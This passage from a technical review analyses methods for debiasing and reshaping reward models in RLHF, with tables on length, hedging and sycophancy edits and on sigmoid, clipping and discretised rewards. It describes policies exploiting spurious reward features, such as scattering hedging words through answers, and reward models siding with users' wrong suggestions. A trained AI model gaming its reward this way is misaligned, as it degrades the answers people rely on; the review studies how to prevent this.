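m′ = m − αg, where g = (w·p)(p·Δh).

Here g is the part of the original margin that comes from p. It equals the pair's difference along p multiplied by the head's weight on that direction. If the first response originally ranked higher, the ranking flips when αg is greater than m.

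Suppose the first response leads by 1.2 and 0.9 of that comes from its length. The Bradley-Terry formula turns each margin into a predicted chance that a person would prefer the first response:

| Edit strength α | Margin | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 1.5 | −0.15 | 46% |

The order changes at α = 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33. At strength 1 the first response still wins, because it leads by 0.3 on everything other than length. At 1.5 the edit penalises length enough to outweigh that lead. In general, a pair flips at strength 1 only if the original loser led on everything other than the attribute. Above strength 1, the edit also flips some pairs in which the original winner led on everything else. If g is negative, the attribute counted against the original winner, so the edit widens its lead and the pair can't flip.

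The same condition applies to other corrections if αg is redefined. For a length calibration, αg is the difference between the amounts subtracted from the two scores. For a correction that uses several perpendicular directions, it is the sum of their contributions.

A modification most easily reverses the ranking of two responses when their scores are close. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is long, uses bold text and includes a made-up "autumn hormone", while the other is short and correct. The reward model FsfairX originally scored them −3.0312 and −3.0468, so the false answer ranked higher. After the modification, the scores were −3.1250 and −3.0625, and the correct answer ranked higher.

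All four scores are multiples of 1/64, allowing for rounding in print. This is the gap between neighbouring numbers of this size in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which many language models run. The false answer's original lead was therefore probably the smallest the model could output, so the two answers were nearly tied before the edit.

### Helpful and harmful flips

A flip is helpful if it puts the better response ahead and harmful if it puts the better response behind. Benchmark accuracy reflects only the difference between the two:

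change in accuracy = (helpful flips − harmful flips) / number of pairs.

If a reward model ranks 700 of 1,000 pairs correctly, a modification could correct 100 of the misranked pairs, reverse 100 of the correct ones and leave accuracy at 70%. At most, it could correct all 300 misranked pairs and reverse 300 correct ones, which would change the order of 60% of the pairs without changing accuracy.

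The hedging experiment by Fein and colleagues shows both kinds of flip from one edit. They set out the order that they wanted. A direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, which should beat a hedged wrong answer, which in turn should beat a direct wrong one. The edit removed the direction that separates hedged from direct answers. For Skywork-Llama-8B on multiple-choice maths questions, the results were:

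| Desired ranking | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wrong answer above direct wrong answer | 0.7% | 60.2% |
| Hedged correct answer above direct wrong answer | 26.5% | 68.1% |
| Direct correct answer above hedged correct answer, on questions the model gets right | 100.0% | 59.9% |

The flips in the top two rows are mostly helpful. In the bottom row, the edit reversed the desired order for 40% of the questions that the model could answer. Fein and colleagues say the edited models still prefer direct answers when they are right, which is true for a majority of questions, but a much smaller one than before. These harmful flips probably do less harm than the helpful ones do good, since both responses in the bottom row are correct.

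In the paper's summary, the five reward models have a mean accuracy of 70.1% on RewardBench 2 both before and after the hedging edit, although the models' separate results average 69.8% after it. The edit still reversed the ranking in 257 pairs. Each pair compared the good response with the highest-scoring bad one, so every reversal either corrected an error or created one, and the corrections and new errors must have largely cancelled out.

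Fein and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate, from 1 to 10, how much uncertainty the responses in these pairs expressed. The average was 2.40 for the responses the original models preferred and 3.29 for those the edited models preferred. This is good evidence that the edit still acts on hedging in unfamiliar data. A developer can't tell from these ratings how many of the 257 flips put the better response ahead.

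### What a five-point margin can establish

The length edit lowered the mean score on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to check whether the average loss was smaller than a chosen margin, here five percentage points. They found strong evidence that it was (p < 0.001), though the test can't show that there was no loss.

Five points is a wide margin. Fein and colleagues chose it to match the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard, so an edit that dropped the best model to about fifth place could nearly pass. Skywork-Llama-8B gets 10.6% of items wrong, so losing five points would increase its errors by almost half.

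The separate accuracies (in per cent) are more useful than the mean. The combined edit removes the directions for position, length, hedging and stated confidence:

| Reward model | Unmodified | Length edit | Combined edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4 | 24.2 | 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8 | 69.0 | 68.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8 | 77.9 | 77.9 |
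| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4 | 89.5 | 88.9 |

Most items in RewardBench 2 have one good response and three bad ones, so guessing would get about 25% of them right. DeBERTa scores close to that, which leaves little room for an edit to lower its accuracy. AllenAI-Llama-8B scores further above chance, and it made about 9% more errors after the length edit. All of these edits passed the test, but a test with this margin can't support the abstract's claim that the method works "without degrading reward quality".

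Counting the flips in each direction would be more informative. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, needs only those two counts. For example, 40 harmful flips and 10 helpful ones would give clear evidence of harm, even on a benchmark so large that accuracy barely changed.

### Benchmarks in which style opposes quality

Liu and colleagues report much larger changes for BiasReducer, the method that chooses among prepared edits. These are the average accuracies (in per cent) of five reward models with the version that combines several edits. The middle column shows a rival approach that fine-tunes each reward model on additional preference pairs:

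| Benchmark | Unmodified | Fine-tuned | BiasReducer | Gain from BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 50.8 | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 6.9 |

The importance of these gains depends on how the benchmarks were built. Arena-StyleConflict has 1,000 pairs from a public collection of human judgements on chatbots' answers. In every pair, people preferred the shorter response, and the longer one is at least 1.3 times as long and has at least as much formatting. A program that always chose the shorter response would score 100%. On both this benchmark and RM-Bench-Hard, any flip towards the plainer response is helpful, because neither contains pairs in which it would be harmful.

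The unmodified models score 32.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, well below the 50% expected from random choice, and the edited models score 50.8%, which is about chance. An edit could produce this gain just by stopping the models from favouring long, formatted answers, without improving how they judge content.

Some of the gain comes from penalising length. A single length edit to the reward model Qwen3-1.7B raised its Arena-StyleConflict score by 4.0 points at strength 1 and by 16.4 points at the larger strength that the method chose. The flip condition implies that, in most of the additional pairs ranked correctly at the larger strength, the longer response still scored higher at strength 1. The edited model ranked these pairs correctly only because it had begun to penalise length.

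The gains on RM-Bench-Hard also vary by subject. Average accuracy rose from 26% to 45% in chat, from 32% to 44% in code, from 41% to 48% in maths and from 85% to 90% in safety. In chat, code and maths, the edited models still ranked the worse response higher more than half the time.

JudgeBiasBench is somewhat better evidence. Its pairs also test whether superficial qualities sway a reward model, but those qualities include appeals to authority, sentiment and concreteness, which are not among BiasReducer's seven attributes. BiasReducer's gains ranged from 1.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B to 13.4 for Mistral-7B, and fine-tuning did better for two of the five models.

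BiasReducer allows accuracy on ordinary pairs to fall by up to two points, a net loss of up to 263 of the 13,172 pairs. An edit that reversed 1,000 correct rankings and fixed 740 wrong ones would stay within that limit. A fuller test would include pairs in which the better response has the richer style. RM-Bench has such pairs, labelled Easy, but Liu and colleagues report results only for the Hard ones.

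### Gains on some pairs and losses on others

Shinoda and colleagues report both. For each attribute, they also split the original RewardBench pairs into a biased subset, in which the better response has more of the attribute, and an unbiased subset, in which it has less. A reward model that scores responses higher just for having more of the attribute does well on the biased subset and badly on the unbiased one.

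CIRM (Causal Intervention for Reward Models) works on individual neurons throughout the network. It uses 500 examples from RewardBench to measure how each neuron's activation at the last token correlates with five attributes: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each attribute, it selects the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations. When the reward model scores a new response, CIRM replaces the activations of these neurons with their median values.

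After the edit, two responses no longer differ in the selected neurons, so any remaining margin in reward must come from the rest of the network. According to the causal argument, this margin estimates what the preference would be if the responses were alike in the five attributes. This holds only if the selected neurons carry the attributes and little else, which a correlation can't guarantee. Most of the selected neurons are in early layers, so no change to the reward head has the same effect, and a developer has to run the edited model to find out which pairs of responses reverse in rank.

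Shinoda and colleagues chose the number of neurons for each attribute by trying 100 of 16,807 possible combinations on the same 500 examples. The search selected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a model with 2 billion parameters, and only 0.085% in FsfairX, which has 7 billion. They compared CIRM with a length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 for every character, and with the length calibration of Huang and colleagues. These are the accuracies (in per cent) for FsfairX:

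| Correction | RewardBench, better response longer | RewardBench, better response shorter | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.14 | 77.93 | 88.43 | 49.82 | 71.33 |
| Length penalty | 93.45 | 85.12 | 82.39 | 59.55 | 73.02 |
| Length calibration | 93.45 | 85.95 | 59.64 | 80.07 | 71.28 |
| CIRM | 95.25 | 78.02 | 88.95 | 49.04 | 71.24 |

The length calibration raised FsfairX's accuracy by 30 points on the Hard pairs and lowered it by 29 on the Easy pairs, where the better response has the richer style. Overall accuracy changed by only 0.05 points, so neither the overall score nor the Hard score alone shows the full effect. Before the calibration, FsfairX was 39 points more accurate on the Easy pairs than on the Hard ones. Afterwards it was 20 points less accurate on the Easy pairs, so the calibration had reversed the preference for richer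 style.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the plainer response is better. The calibration breaks even when Easy and Hard pairs are about equally common. If the better response had the richer style in 70% of pairs, accuracy would fall by about 11 points (0.7 × 28.8 − 0.3 × 30.3). On RewardBench, the calibration raised overall accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points where the better response was longer and rose by 8.0 where it was shorter.

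Shinoda and colleagues present the absence of a trade-off as CIRM's main advantage. CIRM avoided the trade-off on FsfairX mostly because it had very little effect, raising overall RewardBench accuracy from 86.68% to 86.80%, or by about three pairs in 2,500. On GRM, where CIRM changed far more neurons, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% on Hard pairs but fell from 86.7% to 86.2% on Easy ones, a small version of the same trade-off. Both models also did slightly worse on the unbiased subset for paragraphs, contrary to what Shinoda and colleagues expected.

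The edited reward models were also used to label training data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it had each generated five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a preference pair. The policy was then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model during training.

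With GRM's labels, CIRM raised Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 47.5% to 50.1%, and its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for longer answers, from 37.5% to 41.9%. The length penalty raised the length-controlled rate further, to 44.5%, but lowered the plain win rate to 40.2%. With the same reward model, CIRM slightly lowered Gemma's plain win rate and reduced its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.01 to 7.89. The paper's claim that CIRM maintained or improved MT-Bench scores is therefore too strong.

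With FsfairX's labels, the length-controlled win rate improved for both policies. Less length bias in the labels can't explain this, because the preferred response was the longer one in 63.19% of pairs before the edit and 63.35% after it.

Correcting for one attribute can also give others more influence on the ranking. With the length penalty on GRM, Gemma's answers to the MT-Bench questions were shorter than with unmodified GRM, but their average number of exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66. The average was 0.62 with the length calibration and 0.49 with CIRM, which targets exclamation marks directly.

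### Overcorrection

Before any edit, four of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested already penalised verbosity, probably because their training overcorrected for length bias. To measure the effect on rankings, the researchers paired an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem (184 words on average) with either a concise correct solution or a verbose rewrite of it. Both versions are correct, so a model without length bias should choose them over the wrong solution equally often. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

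| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after length edit | Verbose, after length edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points when the correct solution was padded. Its penalty on length was large enough to put a wrong solution ahead of a right one, whereas preferring the concise version of the same solution would be harmless. In the flip condition, the correct solution's g is negative, so removing the length direction raises its margin. This edit recovered 19 of the 25 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B and hardly changed its accuracy with concise solutions. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement of 2.1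 points was not statistically significant.

A count of harmful flips can overstate the damage done by an edit. DeBERTa's accuracy with verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6% after the edit, but the model did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, so the 83.7% must have come from length. The edit removed correct rankings that the model had reached for the wrong reason. Ranking by length would still have been useful to someone whose correct solutions were always the long ones, but it would have misled anyone else.

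### Correlation across prompts and within one prompt

A correlation between reward and length pooled over many prompts can give a misleading picture of how an edit affects selection, because best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt. Consider two prompts with two responses each:

| Prompt | Length in words | Reward | Reward after subtracting 4 for the essay prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 50 | 1 | 1 |
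| Short question | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Essay | 500 | 5 | 1 |
| Essay | 600 | 4 | 0 |

In the original rewards, the pooled correlation between reward and length is 0.92, although the shorter response ranks higher in both pairs. Subtracting 4 from both essay rewards changes the correlation to −0.16 but does not change either ranking. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same for both sets of rewards.

The same caution applies to the pooled correlations on RewardBench 2. After Fein and colleagues' length edit, these fell sharply for DeBERTa, rose for AllenAI-Llama-8B and rose slightly for the three Skywork models (0.47 to 0.50, 0.27 to 0.31 and 0.30 to 0.31). The rises fit the maths results, where the edit reduced a penalty on length. But AllenAI-Llama-8B's pooled correlation of 0.37 before the edit doesn't mean that it favoured the longer of two responses to the same prompt, and on AlpacaEval its average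 within-prompt correlation was slightly negative. The drop for DeBERTa is more convincing because the maths test, which compares solutions to the same problem, shows a change in the same direction.

Length can still influence the order of responses even if its correlation with the reward is zero within every prompt. Suppose responses of 100, 200 and 300 words receive 0, 1 and 0 for their length alone. The correlation between length and this part of the reward is zero, but the 200-word response has an advantage of 1 over the other two.

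Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that debiasing methods based on the Pearson correlation capture only linear relationships. They instead use mutual information, which is zero only if two quantities are statistically independent. They retrain the reward model with an additional network trained to predict the attribute from the hidden states of both responses. The training penalises hidden states that make this prediction possible, in proportion to a weight λ, while the usual preference loss rewards correct rankings.

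Making a reward model fully independent of an attribute causes ranking errors when that attribute correlates with quality. If people prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs, a reward model whose choice is independent of which response is longer must choose the longer one in exactly half of them, so it ranks at least 10% of pairs wrongly, however well it judges the content. A developer can use the weight λ to enforce only partial independence, but the right amount depends on how much of the association between length and preference is bias.

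### Agreement with right and wrong users

Fein and colleagues studied sycophancy as a preference for answers that match the user's suggestion. They first selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly without a suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the model ranked it higher in 24% of cases for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 31% for Skywork-Llama-8B, 43% for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, 58% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 63% for DeBERTa. When the user suggested the correct answer, where the ideal is 100% for every model, the models ranked it higher in 96%, 89%, 84%, 99.6% and 60% of cases, in the same order.

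To reduce the harmful agreement, they built a probe from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user and projected it out. For this test they measured helpful agreement on different questions, those that the model got wrong without a suggestion. The table gives simple averages, in per cent, over four question sets:

| Reward model | User wrong, model right: before | After | User right, model wrong: before | After |
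|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 | 64.4 | 43.5 | 29.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 | 34.8 | 47.3 | 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 | 18.3 | 43.6 | 25.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 24.5 | 39.2 | 26.5 |

For every model, the edit reduced agreement with users who were right (helpful agreement) by more than agreement with users who were wrong (harmful agreement). Harmful agreement fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, and helpful agreement also fell in all 17. Both rose slightly in two others. In the remaining case, AllenAI-Llama-8B on maths, harmful agreement rose and helpful agreement fell sharply.

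Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful signals in the hidden state, but part of their result follows from how they measured helpful agreement. Suppose a user's suggestion adds s to the reward of the suggested answer, and the model otherwise favours a different answer by q. The model switches to the user's answer when s is greater than q, whether the switch corrects an error or introduces one. Reducing s must therefore lower the rates of both kinds of switch, even if the edit affects only agreement. Whether a reward model should defer to users on questions it gets wrong depends on how often users are right, which an edit to the reward head cannot determine.

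A fairer measure of collateral damage would be the rate of agreement after the edit when both the user and the model are right. The correct answer then leads by q + s before a clean edit and by q after it, so it should still rank higher. Fein and colleagues report this rate only for the unmodified models.

Harmful agreement still averaged between 18% and 64% after the edit, which is better evidence that the problem is hard to remove with a linear edit. A clean removal of s would have brought harmful agreement close to zero, since the model answers these questions correctly without a suggestion.

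## How a modification changes the size and spread of rewards

A modification can preserve the ranking of responses and still change what a policy learns, because most training methods depend on the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Each optimiser is sensitive to only some changes in those gaps. A developer who doesn't account for which changes matter to the optimiser can mistake a weaker reward for a safer one.

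### Which changes each optimiser ignores

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference policy. Each set of rewards below ranks C first and A last. The middle column gives the probabilities of A, B and C under the best policy for the KL-penalised objective with β = 1. The last column gives the rewards after GRPO normalises them over a group with one copy of each response.

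| Rewards of A, B, C | KL-penalised optimum | GRPO's normalised rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 9%, 24%, 67% | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 9%, 24%, 67% | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 2%, 12%, 87% | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 1.8, 2 | 7%, 42%, 51% | −1.41, 0.59, 0.82 |

Best-of-n treats all four sets alike.

Adding 10 to every reward changes nothing for any of the methods, since the constant cancels out of the KL-penalised optimum and GRPO subtracts it with the group's mean. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) confirmed this for PPO in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Their results stayed the same when they subtracted a separate reference reward for each prompt and changed nothing else.

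Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β, and raises C's share from 67% to 87%. GRPO normalises rewards, which cancels the doubling, and it applies the KL penalty separately, so the balance between reward and penalty stays the same. Some versions of PPO also normalise, but usually after subtracting the KL penalty, so doubling the rewards still makes the penalty relatively weaker.

In the last row, B's reward has moved close to C's. This affects both kinds of training, because shifting or rescaling the rewards cannot undo it. GRPO previously neither raised nor lowered B's probability, but now raises it almost as strongly as C's.

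### The gap between good and bad responses after editing

Fein and colleagues recorded the average rewards of good and bad responses on RewardBench 2 before and after each of their edits. The largest changes were in Skywork-Llama-8B:

| Direction removed | Good responses | Bad responses | Gap | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.06 | −2.16 | 20.22 | 89.4 |
| Length | 18.13 | −1.71 | 19.84 | 89.5 |
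| Stated confidence | 11.92 | −0.45 | 12.38 | 89.4 |
| Position | 9.07 | −2.79 | 11.86 | 89.4 |
| Hedging | 3.34 | −1.89 | 5.23 | 89.3 |
| Combined | 2.81 | −2.19 | 5.00 | 88.9 |

The combined edit shrinks the gap to a quarter of its original size and lowers accuracy by half a point. The hedging edit alone produces nearly all of this effect. The two figures for the combined edit come from slightly different edits, because only the accuracy figure includes the removal of stated confidence.

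The other models changed less. These are the gaps for all five:

| Reward model | None | Length | Position | Hedging | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 20.22 | 19.84 | 11.86 | 5.23 | 5.00 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 10.68 | 10.07 | 6.94 | 7.64 | 5.52 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 3.65 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 2.95 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 2.81 | 2.49 | 2.76 | 2.95 | 2.54 |
| DeBERTa | 0.005 | −0.003 | −0.016 | 0.000 | −0.004 |

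For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the hedging edit raised the average reward by 1.02 for good responses and 0.89 for bad ones. Most of this increase is common to both groups, and the common part would not affect training if it were also the same for every response to a given prompt. DeBERTa's average rewards for good and bad responses were already almost equal before the edit, as expected of a model that scores near chance on this benchmark.

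Fein and colleagues take the narrowing as a sign that the edits worked. They say that it comes mainly from outlying rewards moving towards the centre, as would happen if surface features had been inflating some rewards and deflating others. This explanation is hard to believe for the hedging edit to Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing the direction that separates hedged answers from direct ones eliminated 74% of the gap in average reward between good and bad responses on a general benchmark, and those responses are unlikely to differ mostly in hedging. More likely, the direction also carries information about general quality that other directions duplicate, so the rest of the head ranks responses in nearly the same order but on a smaller scale. We can't tell which explanation is right from average rewards. Correlating the old and new rewards among responses to the same prompt would be a better check,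 since a correlation close to 1 would mean that the edit had done little except rescale them.

A smaller reward scale does not in itself mean the model is damaged. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 20.22 gives odds of about 600 million to one that the good response is preferred, while a gap of 5 gives about 150 to one. Both odds are far too high for a model that gets one item in ten wrong.

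### Why a weaker reward can look safer

If the edit to Skywork-Llama-8B only divided every reward gap by four, KL-penalised training at a fixed β would be equivalent to training on the original reward with β multiplied by four.

The effect on drift is larger than fourfold. If the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, weighting each response by exp(r/β) moves the average reward up by s²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence between the two reward distributions, and therefore between the two policies, is

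KL = s²/(2β²).

Dividing s by four cuts the KL divergence to a sixteenth and its square root, d, to a quarter.

On the curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks and then falls back to its starting value at 2.72 times the peak distance. If training against the original reward ended there, training against the shrunken reward would end at 0.68 times the peak distance, where the policy has 94% of the maximum gain. Shrinking the reward would seem to have fixed over-optimisation, but the reward model would still rank every response as before, with the same faults, and raising β would have worked just as well.

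The opposite error is also possible. An edit that removes a fault in the reward model may seem to make the policy less capable, because the smaller rewards have not moved the policy far enough for the benefit to show.

Developers can avoid both mistakes by comparing rewards at equal KL divergence. They train several policies on each reward with different values of β, plot the gold reward against the KL divergence, and see which curve is higher. Wang and colleagues did this for the transformation described below and needed a smaller penalty with the transformed reward to reach the same KL divergence. Developers can use less compute by multiplying the modified reward by a constant so that its spread among the reference policy's responses to one prompt matches that of the original reward. This equalises the optimisation pressure only at the start of training, because the spread changes as the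 policy changes.

Best-of-n makes it easy to compare two rewards at equal KL divergence. If there are no ties, the divergence depends on n and not on the reward, so using the same n for both rewards gives the same divergence.

GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so dividing every gap by four has no effect, but the normalisation can also amplify noise. Suppose the responses in a group differ mainly in how much they hedge, and an edit reduces the standard deviation of their rewards from 4 to 0.1. GRPO rescales the remaining differences to a standard deviation of 1. If those differences are mostly noise, the policy learns from them as strongly as it learned from the original differences.

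### Clipping and sigmoid-type transformations

Some developers change the size of rewards on purpose, because a reward model is often least reliable where its scores are highest. The transformation that Wang and colleagues proposed reduces the benefit of improving a response that is already good:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Here r_ref is the reward of a response that counts as good enough for the prompt. The formula is derived from the goal of sampling the reference policy's good responses, where "good" means that a judge would prefer the response to the good-enough one. By Bayes' rule, a policy that does this gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) times the chance that the response is good. The KL-penalised optimum is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(u/β), so it matches this policy if exp(u/β) equals that chance. At β = 1, the modified reward u must therefore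 be the logarithm of the chance, which is σ(r − r_ref) under the Bradley-Terry model.

Wang and colleagues compare two responses, one that would beat the good-enough response 99% of the time and one that would beat it 99.9% of the time. A person would hardly notice the difference between them. With β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01.

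Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the sigmoid without the logarithm, σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref comes from an ordinary response by the reference policy. The result always lies between 0 and 1. The two transformations differ most for poor responses. This table shows how much each transformed reward rises per unit of raw reward:

| Raw reward relative to r_ref | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
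|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The log-sigmoid still gives almost full credit for improving a very bad response, while the sigmoid gives very little.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO to be helpful or harmless. For helpfulness, they set r_ref at the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards on each prompt, and for harmlessness, they used the reward of stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". Two judges, a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model, both preferred the policies trained on the transformed reward at every KL level. Those policies also less often formatted answers as lists or told users to consult a professional, both habits that the raw reward encouraged. The larger reward model learned from the same preference data as the one used in training, so it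 may share some of its faults, but the PaLM 2 judge did not have that problem. Because the policies were compared at equal KL, the benefit can't come only from weaker optimisation.

Applying the log-sigmoid with r_ref set to zero for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw reward. Preference training leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards. This constant doesn't affect the optimisers, but it does affect a curved transformation because it shifts where the rewards fall on the curve. The rewards might all fall on the flat part for one prompt and on the steep part for another.

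An increasing transformation can also affect best-of-n if a developer applies it to several rewards and then adds the results. Suppose one response beats the good-enough response 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 99% of the time on one measure and 45% on the other. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, but the log-sigmoid sum is higher for the balanced response. In best-of-n tests with up to 191 samples, adding the transformed rewards produced more responses that improved on both measures than adding the raw rewards did.

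Fu and colleagues compared several reshaped rewards by training Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the results against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored them on MT-Bench:

| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No PPO (starting policy) | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Standardised (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 0.03 | 1.51 |
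| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest 1 | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8 | 5.06 |

All the runs in the table used a KL penalty of 0.005, so the table compares rewards at equal penalty, not equal KL. Rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 preserves their relative gaps, yet it raised the win rate from 0.1% to 67.0%, most of the improvement the sigmoid achieved. This suggests that much of the improvement came from weaker optimisation. Standardising also preserves the relative gaps but failed completely, which fits this explanation because it leaves the rewards on a larger scale, with a standard deviation of 1 instead of a total range of 1. It also fits that raising the penalty on the raw reward from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the win rate, and that the sigmoid did little to improve the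 best checkpoint of a run. The sigmoid mainly kept the policy near its best for longer, as one would expect if the policy were moving more slowly along much the same curve.

Fu and colleagues argue instead that very large rewards are hard for PPO's value model to predict, which makes the policy's updates erratic. They cite as evidence that the sigmoid helped less under GRPO, which has no value model. But GRPO also cancels changes in reward scale, so weaker optimisation would also explain this result. Both explanations could be right, particularly since some of the failures were abrupt. On a different dataset, PPO training with the raw reward collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B but stayed stable with the sigmoid, while Qwen3-4B improved steadily with either reward.

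Clipping failed here, although a fixed ceiling on the reward helped in a separate test. The clipping limits followed a running average of recent rewards, so they probably rose with the policy's scores and never constrained them.

### Discretisation

Discretisation sorts responses into a few groups and gives every response in a group the same reward. This removes small differences wherever they occur, whereas clipping and sigmoids mostly flatten differences at the extremes. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward models are oversensitive, meaning that they give different scores to equally good answers. For example, Novak Djokovic (men's singles) and Robert Farah (men's doubles) are both correct answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, but the reward model Skywork V1 gave them −1.3 and −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who did not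 win, −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

A reward model can be oversensitive even with perfect accuracy. If good answers score between 0.6 and 1.4 and bad ones between −0.4 and 0.4, every good answer outscores every bad one, but two good answers can differ by up to 0.8. When a GRPO group contains only good answers, normalisation scales up those differences until they train the policy as strongly as the differences in a mixed group would, and the policy learns whatever feature causes them.

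The method works in three steps:

1. It scores each response several times while randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's units, and uses the variation to estimate how uncertain the score is.
2. It groups responses so that any two in the same group probably have rewards within a chosen distance of each other.
3. It replaces the rewards with whole numbers that follow the order of the groups.

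If all the responses to a prompt fall into one group, their rewards are equal and GRPO has nothing to amplify.

Discretisation reduces accuracy somewhat. On RewardBench 2 prompts with several correct answers, it raised the share of pairs of equally good answers to which Skywork V1 gave the same score from 42% to 53%. But the share of prompts on which every correct answer scored higher than every wrong one fell from 99% to 75%.

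To test the effect on training, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known fault. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer prompts with checkable instructions, then sorted the answers by whether they followed the instructions and whether they used hedging words such as "possibly". In most of the training pairs, the two answers had the same style, but one was correct and the other wrong. In the rest, the answers were equally correct and the hedged one counted as better. They trained one reward model on a 90–10 mixture of the two kinds of pair and another on an 80–20 mixture.

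With the raw 80–20 reward, policies first improved at following instructions, then got worse as they used more hedging words. By step 112, one answer to a riddle had "possibly" scattered through its sentences. The decline was milder with the 90–10 reward. With discretisation, policies hedged somewhat more but maintained their task performance in both cases. Clipping worked well at 90–10 but failed badly at 80–20.

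Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that when the spurious reward carries more weight, clipping may sacrifice the main reward instead of containing the fault, but they did not test this. A made-up example shows how it could happen. Suppose a correct answer earns 3 and hedging earns 1 under the first reward model, while under the second they earn 2 and 3. Hedging words are easier to detect than correctness, so a reward model could learn a large bonus for them from fairly few pairs. Clipping pulls the highest and lowest rewards back to their nearest neighbours, and discretisation groups rewards that are within 1.5 of each other:

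| Answer | First reward: raw | Clipped | Discretised | Second reward: raw | Clipped | Discretised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, confident | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong, hedged | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Correct, confident | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct, hedged | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

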